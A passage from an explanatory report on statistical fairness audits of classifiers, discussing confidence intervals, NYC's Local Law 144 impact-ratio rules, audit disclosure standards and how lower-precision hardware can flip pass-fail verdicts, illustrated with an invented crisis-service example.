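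The researchers pooled Asian, Black and Hispanic users as "people of color". In the smaller dataset, of 950 users, F1 was 41% for women in this group and 76% for men. In the larger one, of 2,800 users, the order reversed, with 91% for women and 45% for men. Yet the published intervals extend at most 3.5 points either side of each score.

Those intervals come from retraining the classifier 100 times on different samples of users. They show how precisely the researchers know the average score over many retrainings, so more retrainings would narrow them even with no more people in the test. The group that did worst changed between datasets, which suggests that the real uncertainty is much larger, though differences between the datasets may also have contributed to the change. The study gives good reason to suspect a problem for people of color, but weak evidence about whether women or men are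 affected more.

### A tolerance band in practice

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* is closer to the model report. Anterior audited its own software, which recommends either approving a treatment or passing the case to a human reviewer. The company set a tolerance band of five percentage points in advance and used three verdicts like those in the model report, except that the verdict that a gap exists required the interval to lie entirely outside the band.

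The audit had 6,505 cases for sex and found a gap of half a point, with an interval from −1.7 to 0.7. The conclusion that there is no meaningful gap, as the company defines it, is therefore well supported.

Race was missing from the records of 86.9% of the 7,166 cases. That left 757 White patients and 164 others, and the software made only about 11 errors among the 164. The interval for the gap ran from −4.8 to 3.7 points, just inside the band. This met the audit's basic rule for a pass. However, the company called the result inconclusive because the audit had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and because the intervals extended outside the band once the analysis adjusted for the type of treatment and another characteristic.

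Inconclusive was the sensible verdict, mainly because of the adjusted intervals. The missing records are a further reason for caution.

One weakness of the audit is that its five-point margin is large compared with the software's overall error rate, which was about 6%. With that margin, a group with an error rate of 11% would count as practically equal to one with 6%.

The audit also combined wrong approvals and unnecessary reviews, although only unnecessary reviews can delay a patient's treatment. Two groups could have the same error rate even if one had only wrong approvals and the other had only unnecessary reviews and so waited longer. Accuracy has the same flaw at a crisis service because it also combines different kinds of error.

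### Small and unknown categories under New York's hiring law

New York City has rules for what to publish about small groups and missing demographics. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, explain that employers need a new audit every year and must post a summary of the latest one on their websites. The summary must describe the data and give the number of candidates, including those in an unknown category.

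The audit's main score is the impact ratio. For tools that select or reject candidates, this is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the highest such share for any group. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) lets an auditor leave a category out of these ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. According to CIO Dive, the summary must then justify the exclusion and give the number of applicants in the category. This is better than leaving the group out without telling readers.

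A percentage cutoff is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to audit, because detecting a gap depends on the number of positives in the group. At Crisis Text Line, about 195,000 conversations a year have a survey response, so a group with just under 2% of them would have about 3,900. If 10% of those were positives, the group would have about 390, roughly twice the 191 needed to detect a ten-point gap in the invented service. An auditor using a 2% cutoff would still exclude it. In a small service, the same cutoff could include a group that is well above 2% but has only three positives.

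The result also depends on which data the 2% refers to. The rule would allow the auditor to exclude asexual users and the other written answers if it applied to the invented service's 15,000 respondent conversations. If it applied to all 100,000 test conversations, the auditor could also exclude every remaining group except heterosexual users and gay or lesbian users, including "unsure" users, the only group with a demonstrated gap. A minimum number of positives avoids both problems.

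The rule on unknown categories is useful, but it requires only a count of the people whom the auditor could not place in a group, which does not show how the tool treated them. A crisis service can also publish recall for non-respondents.

A crisis service would learn little about missed emergencies from the impact ratio. In the invented example, the classifier flags 12% of conversations from "unsure" users and 14% from gay or lesbian users, the highest share among the named groups. The ratio is 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule, even though the classifier misses 32% of urgent conversations from "unsure" users.

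### What else the report should disclose

Tomar proposes a nine-item standard for audits with incomplete demographic data. It is designed for audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one.

- **What the auditor compared.** The report lists every candidate method, the rule for choosing among them and any candidates that make identical predictions.
- **How to judge the result.** It states how often the recommendation changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete labels, how many labels are missing and whether some groups lose more labels than others.
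- **Who bears the cost.** It gives the gaps for combinations of characteristics, the accuracy for the worst-served group, and which group that is and how often it changes.

The experiment behind the standard shows why such details matter. With no demographic labels available, the recommended method changed in 60.2% of comparisons. But several of the candidates were identical models in that case, and the auditor's rule chose between them alphabetically. Treating identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

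Tomar also found that one common method narrowed gaps by making the model worse for everyone. It lowered both overall accuracy and the worst-served group's accuracy by 13.3 points. A crisis service should therefore publish each group's recall before and after any fix, as well as the gap. The invented service could close the gap for "unsure" users by lowering heterosexual users' recall to 68%, but that would help nobody and miss 108 more urgent conversations.

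Tomar used every label to calculate the gaps, so the experiment does not measure the uncertainty that comes from having few survey answers. The standard also has no item for the number of positives, the confidence interval or the minimum detectable gap. A service should add these three items before using the standard, because the experiment kept every group with at least 25 records, and a group of 25 would have two or three positives at a 10% base rate.

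A report should also identify the exact system tested, including its hardware and arithmetic precision. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran the same models on the same records with different numerical settings. Some settings changed only how the computer rounded its calculations. Others were cheaper, lower-precision configurations like those companies use to run large models, and these could also round the model's stored numbers. An audit passed if the gap between groups was at most five points.

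The milder changes in rounding altered a few individual decisions but none of the verdicts in the planned analysis. The cheaper configurations altered more. Pass-fail verdicts changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval for the gap contained five points, and in none of the 43 where it did not. The researchers chose this split after seeing the results, but a second language model, tested with a split fixed in advance, showed a similar pattern, with 2 of 5 verdicts changing on one side of the split and 0 of 15 on the other.

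A verdict is more stable when its interval excludes the limit, but it can still change. When Zhang and Chu tried a different decision threshold, one verdict changed even though its interval, 6.5 to 8.1 points, was entirely above the limit.

In one audit, most of an apparent improvement came from selecting more people. With a cheaper configuration, the second language model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which changed the result from a fail to a pass. When the researchers made both versions select the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the result was a fail again.

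The same could happen to a crisis service that moves its classifier to cheaper hardware and keeps the old threshold. The service should rerun the audit's test conversations after the move and compare the number of flags as well as the recall for each group.
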